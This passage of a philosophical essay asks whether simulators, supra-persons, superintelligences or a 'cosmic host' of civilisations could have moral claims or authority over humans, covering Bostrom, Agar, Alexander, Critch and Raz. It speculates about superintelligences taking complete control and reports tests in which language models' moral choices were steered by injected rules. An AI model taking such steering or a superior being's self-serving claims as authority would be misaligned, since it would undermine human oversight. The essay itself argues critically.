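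Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run an experiment that could give us clear evidence either way. He doubts that we could design one, because simulators could fake the results. He thinks philosophical arguments about simulations are safe, since unsimulated civilisations would come up with them too.

The simulators' computing power might also be limited. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that simulating a posthuman civilisation might take too much computing power, in which case we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become posthuman. In the later FAQ he adds that simulators might stop a simulated civilisation from using too much computing power, or might end the civilisation without necessarily ending the people in it. If we had good evidence of such a limit, we would have a duty to stay below it, much as passengers in a small boat have a duty not to overload it, whoever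 owns it.

But we would need that evidence, because for almost any act, we can imagine one simulator that would end the world if we did it and another that would end it if we didn't. Without a reason to expect one over the other, these possibilities cancel out, as the rewards for fasting do. Greene's argument is stronger because it explains why a simulator might object to the experiment. We also can't blame people for breaking a simulator's rule that they couldn't have discovered.

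A simulator's purpose could trigger duties in the same way. Suppose it runs our world to study a disease that is killing people in its own world, and it asks us to keep honest records of our symptoms. If keeping the records is easy and would save many lives, we probably ought to do it, because we should help people when it takes little effort. We would owe this to the patients, even though they live outside our world. If the records took up half our waking hours, we could reasonably refuse, as we could if a hospital in our own world asked the same.

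## Whether greater beings have greater claims on us

If people ought to keep medical records for a simulator, it is because patients in its world need them. The simulator's request is only how people learn of the need. A superior being's own needs could also give people duties, even if it requested nothing. Suppose a silent machine is in agony every Wednesday because our kitchens use the electricity that would relieve it. Anyone who found this out would probably have a duty not to cook on Wednesdays.

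A superintelligent being might have a stronger claim on us than another human would because it had more at stake, as a man about to lose a leg has more at stake than a man about to lose a toe. It might also have a higher moral status, so that even an equal loss would matter more when it fell on that being. David DeGrazia, however, tentatively defends the view that all sentient beings have the same status (described in Douglas, 2012, *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*). On this view, we should normally save a human rather than a dog, but only because the human has more or stronger interests.

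### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagines "utility monsters", which gain far more well-being from people's sacrifices than those people lose. He uses them to argue against utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being in total.

Suppose ten people have one loaf of bread each. A loaf keeps a person alive for a day, which is worth 10 units of well-being, but it would give a utility monster 1,000 units. If one person gives the monster a loaf, total well-being rises by 990. Giving bread to an ordinary hungry person would soon stop raising the total, because someone who has eaten four loaves gets very little from a fifth. The monster enjoys its tenth loaf as much as its first. The total is 100 units if the people keep their bread and 10,000 if the monster eats it all, so a utilitarian has to say that the people should starve.

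The utility monster doesn't give anyone orders, and it needn't be intelligent. A creature no more intelligent than a slug would qualify if it enjoyed bread enough.

Nozick calls the conclusion unacceptable, and most people agree. But the monster may still have some claim on us. Most of us think we should give a loaf to a stranger who needs it much more than we do, and that we may stop giving before we starve.

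### Super-beneficiaries

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that computers could make something like Nozick's monsters real. They find the word "monster" offensive, so they use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources.

A digital mind could be a super-beneficiary because it needs little energy to run. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it could support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than we do and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

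Its pleasures could be stronger too. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal affects those chances nearly as much. Natural selection may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, and designers could build minds without this imbalance. If well-being is getting what one wants, they could also build a mind whose only wish is already satisfied, such as the wish that there be at least fourteen stars.

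Shulman and Bostrom also list the ease of copying digital minds as one way super-beneficiaries could arise. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that this confuses a single being whose claims outweigh ours with many beings whose combined claims do. The objection is right. A billion digital minds just like ours would have a very strong joint claim, but so would a billion humans, and none of these minds would be superior to us. Derek Parfit thought it hard to imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life, whereas it is easy to imagine millions more lives. So the surest way for other minds to outweigh us is by being more numerous, which doesn't require any of them to be greater than we are.

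Superintelligence doesn't guarantee a stronger claim either. On most accounts of well-being, nothing could be good or bad for a machine that reasoned brilliantly but felt and wanted nothing. Even a superintelligence that could feel might be an inefficient way to produce well-being. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if well-being grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs as it gets bigger, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the greatest total.

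God has no claim on us based on need or harm if, as many theologians hold, he lacks nothing and nobody can harm him. A being that simulates our world can't eat our food, but it might want to reclaim the computer that runs the simulation.

If super-beneficiaries did exist, simple utilitarianism would require us to hand over all our resources and let humanity perish once it stopped being useful. Many other moral theories treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and forbid taking other people's. But Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary liberal principles could still lead to harm for humans. Suppose a government pays every citizen the same basic income, and digital citizens copy themselves until they vastly outnumber humans. The payment could then fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead rationed the money by benefit, it would buy a year of life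 for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

The digital citizens could also outvote humans and change the property laws. They might then have real political authority over us, but only as a majority of equal citizens, since their greater capacity for pleasure wouldn't give them extra votes.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. For a utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans could also do very well. If digital minds made the world a million times richer, 0.01% would be a hundred times what humans have now. The arrangement would be difficult to maintain once humans are the weaker party.

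### Is there a status above personhood?

The interests of a being with higher moral status could outweigh ours even if it had no more at stake. Shulman and Bostrom call such a being a super-patient. They cite Shelly Kagan's view that the weight of an interest depends on the status of whoever has it. On this view, if a being's status were three times ours, its headache would matter three times as much as an equally painful one of ours.

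Allen Buchanan doubts that any moral status is higher than a person's. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), he treats personhood as a threshold. On the Kantian account he discusses, a person is someone who can act on reasons and take part in holding people accountable. Some people do this much better than others, but everyone who can do it at all has the same status. Similarly, citizens in many countries get one vote at eighteen and don't get more as they grow older. If Buchanan is right, a superintelligence that could reason and answer for its actions would be a person with the same moral status as us.

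The American philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks this equality is hard to defend. His *Challenges to Human Equality* (2008) considers the common belief that killing any person is equally wrong, whatever that person is like. The capacities that seem to matter, such as rationality and self-control, come in degrees. Someone just above the threshold differs very little from someone just below it, but a great deal from the most capable person alive. It is odd that the tiny difference should matter so much when the large one doesn't matter at all.

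McMahan could avoid this oddity by making moral status rise smoothly with capacity. But then cleverer humans would count for more than others, which he finds deeply counterintuitive, and he admits he has no comfortable answer to this problem. Anyone who says a superintelligence outranks us simply because it is more intelligent faces the same problem.

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, asks whether there might be a second threshold of moral status above ours. He imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He suspects Buchanan is right that having our existing capacities to a greater degree wouldn't raise anyone's moral status. But self-consciousness seems to have emerged when simpler capacities in our animal ancestors improved together, and further improvements might produce something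 equally new. For example, supra-persons might experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view. McMahan finds the idea that we are already at the top "too congenial to be true", though he says his speculations prove nothing.

In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, Terrill (2021) argues that people who base moral status on respect for persons should accept more than the mere possibility of a higher threshold.

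The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks moral statuses higher than ours are likely. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2012), he uses a distinction between strong and weak thresholds that he credits to Thomas Douglas. Above a strong threshold, no improvement changes a being's status. Above a weak one, moderate improvements don't change it, but large ones might. A language school that sorts its students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish uses weak thresholds. Students in the intermediate class vary in ability, but one who improves enough moves up. Similarly, all humans could have equal moral status despite our differences, even if a higher status exists.

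Buchanan had asked what this higher status would be like. Agar replies that we shouldn't expect to be able to say. If a mental capacity confers the status, then to understand that capacity properly is to have it, and we don't. This seems too strong, since we can understand McMahan's example of experiencing someone else's mental states without being able to do it. Agar's argument that higher statuses probably exist goes like this:

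1. We already know of three statuses, those of rocks (which have zero status), sentient animals and persons.
2. Practical reasoning, like mathematics, can improve without limit.
3. Three statuses fall within the range of minds we know, so it is unlikely that none lies in the vast range above us.
4. Beings that are much cleverer than us would therefore probably recognise a higher status, and we should defer to them if they are sincere. (Agar still finds it absurd that 0.999… equals 1, but believes it because better mathematicians do.)

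*Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?* replies that this kind of induction shows very little unless someone can describe the higher status. The known cases do seem to be weak evidence. If people in some country gain new legal rights at sixteen, eighteen and twenty-one, we can't infer that they will gain more at ninety without knowing why each earlier step mattered. Animals matter more than rocks because animals can suffer, and persons seem to matter more than other animals because they can reason about how to live. Agar doesn't identify a similar reason why post-persons would matter more than persons.

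His appeal to deference is also risky. A superintelligence that told us it outranked us would be testifying in its own favour, and we might be unable to check whether it was sincere. McMahan's suspicion of conclusions that suit the people who draw them applies to that machine as much as to us.

### What supra-persons could do to us

McMahan points out that hardly anyone believes people are absolutely inviolable. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that it is permissible to kill one innocent person if that is the only way to save about a thousand others from being murdered. If supra-persons have a higher status, saving 950 or 900 of them might be enough to justify killing one human. Killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 humans.

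These numbers don't clearly show a difference in status, because McMahan also supposes that supra-persons live longer and are capable of much more well-being, so they would lose more by dying. Someone who thought that all persons had the same status, but that bigger losses counted for more, could accept the same numbers.

Agar expects supra-persons (he calls them post-persons) to be entitled to much more than this. McMahan discusses what Agar calls supreme emergencies, in which killing a few people prevents many deaths. Agar adds supreme opportunities, in which sacrificing someone brings a large benefit. Humans do painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. By the same reasoning, supra-persons could experiment on us, and we would be good subjects if they had descended from us. We would also be last in line for any treatment they discovered, just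 as no hospital would treat a monkey with Parkinson's disease before a human patient.

At present we don't allow such experiments on people, however useful they would be. Agar considers two explanations. People may be protected because they can reason, in which case the arrival of supra-persons would change nothing. Or they may be protected because nobody ranks above them, in which case they would lose this protection against supra-persons. Agar prefers the second explanation because wherever we know of a gap in status, we think it permissible to sacrifice the lower being for the higher, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys.

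But these examples fit both explanations equally well, since neither carrots nor monkeys are persons. They don't show what it would be permissible to do to a being that can reason but isn't at the top. Our treatment of animals may also be a poor guide. McMahan thinks that most of the harm we do to them is for trivial pleasures, such as the extra enjoyment we get from a meal with meat over one without.

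Agar infers that we shouldn't create supra-persons. He argues that once they existed, we couldn't complain when they rightly sacrificed us, but we could complain about whoever had made them. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the claim that higher statuses are possible but rejects this inference, because even ordinary humans might be safer overall than they are now if, for example, supra-persons cured cancer. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) also grants that supra-persons are possible and accuses Agar of favouring ordinary persons. Agar can answer that we have no duty to create beings whose needs would take precedence over ours, but that answer doesn't help if they already exist.

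### Claims without commands

If Agar is right, supra-persons would be permitted to sacrifice some of us, but that doesn't settle whether we would have to cooperate. Even if it is permissible to kill one person to save a thousand, it doesn't follow that she must let herself be killed. Hobbes's argument from irresistible power had a similar gap, since it showed at most that God does no wrong by hurting people.

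A being with greater interests or a higher status could give us duties. We might have to help it when it is in need, avoid harming it, and perhaps give up something important to save it in an emergency. Scotus's rule against hating God is a duty of this kind, because it rests on God's nature and needs no command.

These duties, like duties of gratitude, do not give the being a right to be obeyed. A newborn baby, for example, has strong claims on its parents but no authority over them. Pufendorf denied that an excellent nature gives anyone a right to command, and the debate about supra-persons contains few arguments against his view.

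*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* discusses the argument that comes closest to giving greater beings a claim to rule us. We think it is permissible to set up democratic institutions that children can't vote in and that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might therefore have a right to set up institutions that we couldn't take part in, even if these displaced our own. But being shut out of an institution doesn't oblige anyone to obey it. Canadians, for example, can't vote in French elections and don't have to follow French law at home. At most, we would have a duty not to sabotage the new institutions.

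If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a being's wishes might seem more like commands. Suppose a machine wants everyone to fast on Wednesdays, for no further reason, and wants this far more strongly than any human has ever wanted anything. Its well-being then depends on our fasting, and if it had wanted silence on Tuesdays instead, we would have had the same reason to be silent.

It is hard to show that a machine has a greater claim on us because its preferences are stronger. Shulman and Bostrom explain that the standard mathematical account of preferences measures how strongly someone wants one thing compared with the other things they want. Multiplying all the numbers by a thousand describes the same choices, so we can't use the account to show that a machine wants something a thousand times more than we do. Some philosophers also deny that satisfying unreasonable preferences,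 such as a man's obsessive wish to count blades of grass, makes anyone better off.

Even if we set these difficulties aside, our reason to fast would come from the machine's wish, not its order. We would have the same reason if it had never spoken to us and we had learned of its wish from a leaked file. If it ordered us to fast but didn't care whether anyone did, we would have no reason to fast. By contrast, a captain's order to scrub the deck binds her crew even if she doesn't care whether the deck is clean.

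## Bostrom's cosmic host and the norms of distant superintelligences

A captain can give binding orders because sailors share norms that put captains in charge. A superior being might likewise have authority over us if we shared norms with it. Scott Alexander and Nick Bostrom have each suggested that superintelligences could settle on common norms without ever meeting, even if they lived in separate universes.

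### Alexander's superentity

Alexander published *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) on his blog on 1 April, which fell during Passover that year. He mentions a Jewish tradition that laypeople should speculate about God only at Passover, and an atheist one that they should do it only on April Fools' Day, when they can say they were joking. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* remarks that the date gives him plausible deniability. He also ends by admitting that the truth may be more complicated and that he still has to think part of it through. So the essay is a speculation he finds interesting, and he may not believe it. The argument goes roughly like this:

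1. Every universe that mathematics can consistently describe exists, and simpler universes exist "more" than complicated ones.
2. In each universe, life arises and builds a superintelligence that takes complete control.
3. These superintelligences can't affect one another's universes, but they can work out what the simpler ones contain.
4. They can therefore strike bargains without any contact.
5. The best bargain is to merge their values, so they all join a single pact.
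6. The pact gives weak members as much weight as strong ones.
7. It therefore aims at the greatest total utility for everyone, which is the moral law, at least according to utilitarians.

Step 1 comes from the physicist Max Tegmark and is very controversial. Step 2 is a guess about history, since many universes might stay lifeless or divided between rivals.

Alexander explains step 4 with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players sit in separate rooms, each with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each player thinks of a deal, checks the simulation to see whether the other would keep it, and cooperates only if he would. They can both end up cooperating without communicating. Alexander calls this acausal trade. For example, a superintelligence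 that wants paperclips might spare a small civilisation in its own universe, and in exchange a superintelligence in another universe that cares about sentient beings would make paperclips out of an uninhabited star there.

Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, argues that such trade is impossible. He says that a perfect simulation of a universe would itself be a real universe, and that Alexander has assumed real universes can't communicate, so the superintelligence couldn't look at its own simulation. This objection fails because Alexander assumes only that causally separate universes can't communicate, and a simulation isn't causally separate from the computer that runs it.

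Heinen's objection to imperfect simulations is better. A small error would grow over time, and nobody could detect it without seeing the original universe. Simple superintelligences would also fall behind when they tried to simulate more complex ones. They could agree to limit their complexity, but they would need acausal trade to reach that agreement.

The mathematician Andrew Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that the parties don't need to simulate each other, because they can write proofs about each other. He relies on a result called Payor's lemma. Suppose everyone is known to keep the deal if they can prove the statement "if it's provable that we all keep the deal, then we will". If it were provable that everyone keeps the deal, that statement would be provable too, since a conditional is true whenever its second half is. Everyone would then keep the deal, because of the rule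 they follow. This reasoning is itself a proof of the statement, so everyone does keep the deal. The parties still have to know what rules the others follow, which is a demanding requirement when the others are in another universe.

In step 5, Alexander imagines one superintelligence that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. If they fought, the first would have a 60% chance of winning. They could avoid the war by rewriting themselves as a single mind that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Critch points out that merging is risky because one party might first exaggerate its preferences to get more out of the deal, like a self-made utility monster.

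A 60–40 mix also falls short of morality, since it favours whoever would win the war. Alexander therefore needs step 6, which he defends with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. God tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him $5 had it landed heads. It lands heads, and he asks for the $5. Before the toss, being someone who pays had an expected value of $499,997.50 (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $5). After the toss, paying costs you $5 and gains you nothing. Alexander thinks you would want to build a machine that pays, and that a strong superintelligence might likewise be generous to weak ones because it could have been weak itself.

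But the strong superintelligence already knows that the coin has landed in its favour. It will be generous only if it reasons as though it didn't know this, and Alexander says only that the superintelligences might decide to reason this way. If they don't, the pact just reflects the balance of power.

Step 7 has a different problem. If nine members of the pact want paperclips and one wants happy animals, the merged mind will mostly make paperclips, even if all members have equal weight. A utilitarian who cares about pleasure and pain wouldn't call that mind's values the moral law. Wei Dai, commenting on *Acausal normalcy*, suggests that much of the "acausal economy" might consist of machines whose makers failed to give them the intended values.

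Even if the pact does match the moral law perfectly, according to utilitarians people would have had the same duties if no superintelligence had ever joined it. Alexander says that the superentity asks us only to be good people, which we should be anyway. He suggests that it might reward us by simulating a thousand copies of each dying person, so that most of her consciousness continues in the simulation. This reward would give people a motive to be good without giving them any new duties.

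Alexander mentions that contractarians might also accept his conclusion. They hold that morality consists in what certain parties would agree to, so for them the pact could be the source of duties. But humans can't offer a superintelligence much, and they would have only what he calls provisional membership. They would be trying to please the parties to an agreement they didn't help make.

### Why there may be a host

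In his draft outline *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) defines the cosmic host as the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be simulators, galactic civilisations, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom's version doesn't require every superintelligence to merge.

He thinks such a host probably exists because there are several ways it could. We may live in a simulation, in which case there is at least one simulator. The universe may be infinite, and would then contain infinitely many advanced civilisations. It would be infinite if it were flat, much the same everywhere and simply connected (roughly, it doesn't loop back on itself). Some theories in physics imply that there are many universes, and some religions imply that there is a god. Humans might also create members of the host by building superintelligences.

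These possibilities make it fairly likely that somebody far more advanced than us exists somewhere. They are much weaker evidence that anyone has established norms for the cosmos. Bostrom counts even civilisations that work against each other as a host, and most civilisations in an infinite universe could never reach one another. In *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024), Lincoln Cannon treats the host as something that functions as God, but under Bostrom's definition it could have God's power over the cosmos without being good.

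Bostrom suggests two ways a host could come to have norms. Its members might converge, for instance because all sufficiently advanced societies end up with similar values. Or they might start with different values and coordinate, either by meeting or by predicting each other's choices, much as in Alexander's essay.

The host might also influence places it can't reach. Suppose a distant civilisation wants us to treat animals well and knows we care about another species in its region. It could treat that species better if it predicted we would be kind to animals. If we worked this out, we would have a reason to be kind to animals.

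That reason is prudential in a broad sense, because it depends on getting something we want. Bostrom compares us to a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior one. The worker should keep track of what the senior manager wants, even if she never meets him, because his wishes affect how the junior manager will treat her. Unlike a duty, this reason gets weaker as the consequences become less likely. The same is true of the reason for good behaviour in Bostrom's 2003 suggestion that simulators might reward it.

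### Norms as part of morality

Bostrom also gives moral grounds for respecting cosmic norms. The most ambitious is that these norms, or idealised versions of them, may be part of what morality is. The host would then be a source of moral obligations. The underlying theory comes from *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom 2022), also a draft.

His account there starts with blame. People learn to predict what will make others angry, and groups develop norms about what to condemn. On this view, a society's moral norms are the patterns of praise and blame that its members would show if they were slightly better informed and more consistent. Suppose villagers condemn a baker for poisoning the well, but the water was already bad when she arrived. They would stop blaming her if they knew this, so she hasn't broken a moral norm. The improvement has to be slight because the theory is meant to help people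 predict how others will treat them. Knowing that the villagers would forgive her only after a million years of reflection wouldn't help her predict how they will treat her today.

Communities also belong to larger communities, as a family belongs to a nation. The cosmic host might be at the top of this hierarchy, and its norms would form a "higher morality". A dissenter whose whole society condemned her could still be right by the host's standards. Superintelligences might have done the million years of reflection that the villagers can't do.

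This account suits obligation quite well, because obligation is also tied to blame, but it is hard to extend to the host. The villagers' blame matters to the baker because she lives among them. A civilisation in another galaxy has probably never heard of her. If its norms apply to her anyway, it must be because she belongs to its community, and existing in the same cosmos seems too little to make her a member. A monastery's rule of silence doesn't bind people who live down the road, even though they are in the same country.

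Bostrom also sees a danger that if morality depends on a group's norms, the weak may suffer, because powerful members have more say in those norms. One of his replies is that moral words may work like "water" on Putnam's account, and keep referring to the same thing even when we talk about imaginary societies. If our society had adopted the norm "might makes right", its members might have said something true in saying so, but they would have meant something different by "right" than we do.

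This reply helps only if our moral words refer to our own norms. In that case "wrong" doesn't mean "condemned by the cosmic host", and the host's norms are no more part of our morality than those of the imaginary society. If our words refer to the host's norms, then might does make right if the host believes it does. Bostrom can use the reply to protect the weak or give the host moral authority, but it's hard to see how he can do both.

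### The train, the house and the new country

Even if cosmic norms aren't part of what morality is, we might have ordinary moral reasons to respect them. Bostrom gives three analogies.

In the first case, you share a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who have all asked to keep the window open. You should probably leave it open, even if you are strong enough to shut it. The reason is the other passengers' interests, since they have to breathe the same air and have as much claim to the compartment as you do.

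This applies to the host only if what we do affects its members. If humans built a superintelligence that spread through the galaxy and used up the galaxy's energy, it might well take something that others needed, and we ought to consider them before building it. But if we all eat lunch on Wednesday, nobody in a distant galaxy will be affected. They may still dislike it, as passengers on another train may dislike your open window, but most people would give that sort of preference very little weight.

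The analogy also reverses the balance of power. You could overpower everyone else in the compartment, and the lesson is that strong people should respect the wishes of others. In the cosmos, the host is the stronger party, so the same lesson implies that it should respect our wishes.

Bostrom's second analogy is a visit to someone's house, where you may have to follow the house rules even if they seem odd and misguided. This analogy is much closer to authority. If your host asks you to take off your shoes, you should do it because she asked, and you would have had to keep them on if she had asked you to. Her request counts because it's her house and you chose to come in. You can leave if you don't like the rules.

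A distant civilisation doesn't own the Earth, and we aren't visiting it. If anything, we are the hosts. Critch suggests that alien civilisations should get our consent before they visit us, because he thinks respect for boundaries is one of the norms most likely to appeal to civilisations everywhere. A simulator has a better claim to be our host, since it may own the computer that our world runs on. But we were born there and can't leave, so we are less like guests than like children who have grown up in a stranger's cellar, and owning the cellar doesn't give the stranger a right to run their lives.

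The analogy with a new immigrant is the most promising. She may have to obey the law even when it is mildly harmful, she had no part in making it, and nobody would catch her breaking it. Part of the reason is that she consented by choosing to move there. Fair cooperation probably matters too. She benefits when other people obey inconvenient laws, so it would be unfair for her not to do her share.

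The argument from consent fails for people who stay on Earth, because they haven't moved into anyone else's territory. The argument from fairness could still work. If a cosmic agreement had kept aggressive civilisations away from us for a million years, and everyone else had made sacrifices to maintain it, we might owe them some cooperation. But we have no evidence that anybody has protected us in this way or even contacted us, so fairness doesn't currently give us a reason to cooperate.

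The analogy fits better if our descendants, or machines we build, set out to join an existing community of civilisations, which is the case Bostrom mainly has in mind. He wants any superintelligence we build to be a "good cosmic citizen" that respects the host's norms, cooperates, and keeps only a permitted share of resources for its own purposes. That seems a reasonable way to treat neighbours, though the duty to do so would come from their interests and from fairness, as it does among humans. The host's norms would determine what the newcomer had to do to be fair, much as a country's traffic laws determine what an immigrant has to do to drive safely there.

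### Norms that nobody has announced

We would have to know the host's norms to follow them, and Bostrom thinks we can guess at some of them. He thinks we should avoid harming things that the host probably cares about, help others cooperate, and be modest and willing to learn. He suggests that the norms might have a simple summary, such as "loving kindness". He also thinks that someone who rescues a bumblebee from her house is, among other things, cooperating "with the great unknown".

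*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, calls Bostrom's humility sensible but "practically weak", because we can't follow norms without knowing them. It proposes a minimal set of norms that any cooperative civilisation might have reason to adopt. Such a civilisation would keep its beliefs accurate, give some weight to every being that matters morally, prioritise preventing extreme suffering, look for compromises with its peers, and avoid irreversible mistakes.

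These lists are plausible, but many human moralists would already accept most of what is on them. This is because we can guess a norm only by finding reasons that would appeal to almost anyone, and those reasons already apply to us. A norm that created a new duty, such as fasting on Wednesdays, would be much harder to guess. One day is as good as another for fasting, so nobody could work out the right day by thinking about it.

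Critch returned to the problem in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). He imagines a game in which a very diverse population of intelligent beings try to give the same answer to a moral question without talking to each other. They know the question and what pressures civilisations must survive to succeed. Critch says that a claim about which answer they would converge on isn't itself a moral verdict. We might learn from the game what the host thinks about theft, but we would still need to know why we should care.

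Bostrom's remaining moral ground is that if moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants, the host is probably better at finding them than we are, since it is better at finding out almost everything else. The host's opinions would then be evidence about our duties but wouldn't create them. Bostrom admits that unless the host contacts us, we can learn its opinions only by thinking about morality ourselves. He recommends imagining how a question would look to someone with a different evolutionary history, which is good advice whether or not the host exists.

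Bostrom also expects a superintelligence to be better than us at working out the norms. *What can we say about the cosmic host* reports early tests in which existing language models faced 30 moral dilemmas after reading rules that gave cosmic norms more or less weight. GPT-5.1 usually chose to reduce suffering, Claude Opus 4.5 favoured human welfare, and Gemini 3 Pro was the most likely to side with the host. A follow-up, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, found that Gemini was still easy to steer when the rules contained only principles about how to make decisions, with no mention of aliens or simulations. The models' answers seem to reflect their training and instructions. They are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could discover, and no evidence of what a host wants.

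A cosmic norm that can't be discovered, like a rule that a simulator keeps secret, can't give anyone an obligation. Critch makes the related suggestion that all civilisations would probably prefer not to have norms that are impossibly hard to discover in the time available.

### Hosts that disagree

The host may also have no common view for us to discover. Bostrom accepts that its members might be in conflict but thinks they could still share some norms. Two countries at war, for example, may both wish that a powerful arbitrator would force them to stop. A good cosmic citizen could support peace between the host's members, as neutral countries do by sending aid and promoting the Geneva Conventions.

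That works for norms about ending wars, but it doesn't help if half of the host wants us to fast on Wednesdays and the other half wants us to feast. Bostrom says in his earlier draft that when a community would still be evenly split after slight idealisation, there may be no fact about who is right. By the same reasoning, a divided host would have no norm about fasting. He also leaves open how his theory deals with infinities. In an infinite universe, both halves could have infinitely many members, so we couldn't find a majority by counting.

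Many advanced civilisations may not take part in a cosmic host. *What can we say about the cosmic host* describes several kinds that astronomers and philosophers have imagined. Some hide because they are afraid of attack. Others shut down for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computing, and when they wake they might disagree with what the host decided in the meantime. The reply also considers the possibility that no host exists yet because nobody has reached an agreement. If humans are early, the first cosmic norms might depend partly on what we build, so we couldn't consult those norms to decide what to build.

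### Votes for the powerful

If the host does reach an agreement, it would have to decide how much each member's wishes count. Bostrom lists some possible systems, including one vote per person, one per civilisation, one per joule of free energy, and more votes for more powerful civilisations. He says we shouldn't insist on the system that seems fairest to us if the cosmic order uses another.

Bargaining tends to favour the powerful. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Acausal normalcy* argues that there is one best compromise between all the values in the universe, and that we should work it out partly from who controls which resources. This makes sense for trade, since someone with a thousand stars can offer more than someone with one, but much less sense as an account of what people owe each other. If one civilisation controls 91% of the energy and nine others have 1%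 each, weighting votes by energy lets the large one decide that the small ones should serve it. The small ones may be wise to comply, but it's hard to believe they would do wrong by escaping.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* usefully distinguishes norms from domination. A norm lasts because several parties expect each other to follow it and hold each other to it, whereas under domination a rule lasts only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort. The more unequal the host's members are, the more prudential and less moral our reasons to comply become. That would return us to Hobbes's argument from irresistible power, except that a coalition would hold the power.

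Bostrom hopes that superintelligences could develop norms that protect the weak, as humans have. Human norms of this kind developed sometimes because one elite needed ordinary people's help against another, and sometimes because powerful people cared. Some generous member of the host might even lend us a little of its influence. If that happened, we would have less to fear from the host's norms and better reason to cooperate with them. But we would be judging those norms by whether they treated the weak decently, a standard we already had.

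## Superior knowledge: Raz's theory of authority and superintelligent AI

A superior being might know much better than we do what decency to the weak requires. If we had grounds for trusting it, we should probably take its moral advice, but advice isn't a command. Joseph Raz tried to explain how better judgement could give someone the power to create duties, first in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and then in a revised version. He asks in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another".

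### Authority as a service

Raz's service conception has four main parts:

- **The normal justification thesis.** The usual way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act better on the reasons you already have if you treated their directives as binding than if you tried to follow those reasons directly.
- **The dependence thesis.** Authorities should base their directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people they direct.
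- **The pre-emption thesis.** A directive replaces the reasons that the authority was supposed to weigh. People shouldn't add it to those reasons as one more consideration.
- **The independence condition.** The matter has to be one where acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself.

*Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas 2011) illustrates pre-emption with a speed limit. A driver who works out the fastest safe speed for every stretch of road will sometimes get it wrong, and she'll drive more safely in the long run if she keeps to the limit. The rest of Raz's theory fits this case too. Officials set the limit for reasons that drivers already had, such as not killing anyone, and hardly anybody's life is worse because they can't choose their own speed.

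Pre-emption also stops people from counting the same reason twice. If a doctor has already taken a drug's side effects into account in telling me to take it, I shouldn't count them again when deciding whether to follow her advice. Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that Raz compares this to the legal rule that the same parties can't reopen a case once a court has decided it.

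A directive replaces only some reasons, though. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager's instructions settle whether another task would be more efficient, but perhaps not whether the assigned task is dangerous or immoral.

An order to fast on Wednesdays fits this theory poorly, because people have no reasons to fast that the being could help them act on. But suppose the power stations can't supply every kitchen every day, so each town has to go without cooking one day a week, and any day will do as long as neighbouring towns have different ones. If the other towns follow the being's timetable, we ought to go without cooking on whichever day it assigns our town.

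This duty is content-independent, but it comes from our duty to share electricity fairly, and a timetable drawn by lot would also have triggered it. The being's intelligence matters less here than the fact that people follow its timetable. Raz thinks that governments get much of their authority from solving such problems, and that a government nobody obeys normally has no authority.

Raz doesn't require people to consent to an authority. Many critics object that political authority needs some special bond between rulers and ruled, and Raz considers whether consent or belonging to a community could provide it. But as Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception*, Raz gives consent only a small role. In marginal cases, it can help make a regime legitimate when it would otherwise fall just short. So although Murphy thinks that even God has no authority over people who haven't submitted,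 Raz's theory could give a superintelligence authority over people who never consented to it.

### Ninety-five against seventy

Suppose you face a hundred decisions, each with one right option and one wrong one. On your own you would get 70 right, and an adviser would get 95 right. If you always follow the adviser, you get 95 right. If you follow it except when you disagree, you get 70 right, because you always do what you would have done without it.

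If your mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's, you should expect to disagree about 32 times. On average, the adviser will be right in 28.5 of those cases and you will be right in 3.5. If you override it every time, you therefore get 25 fewer right answers, which is the difference between 95 and 70.

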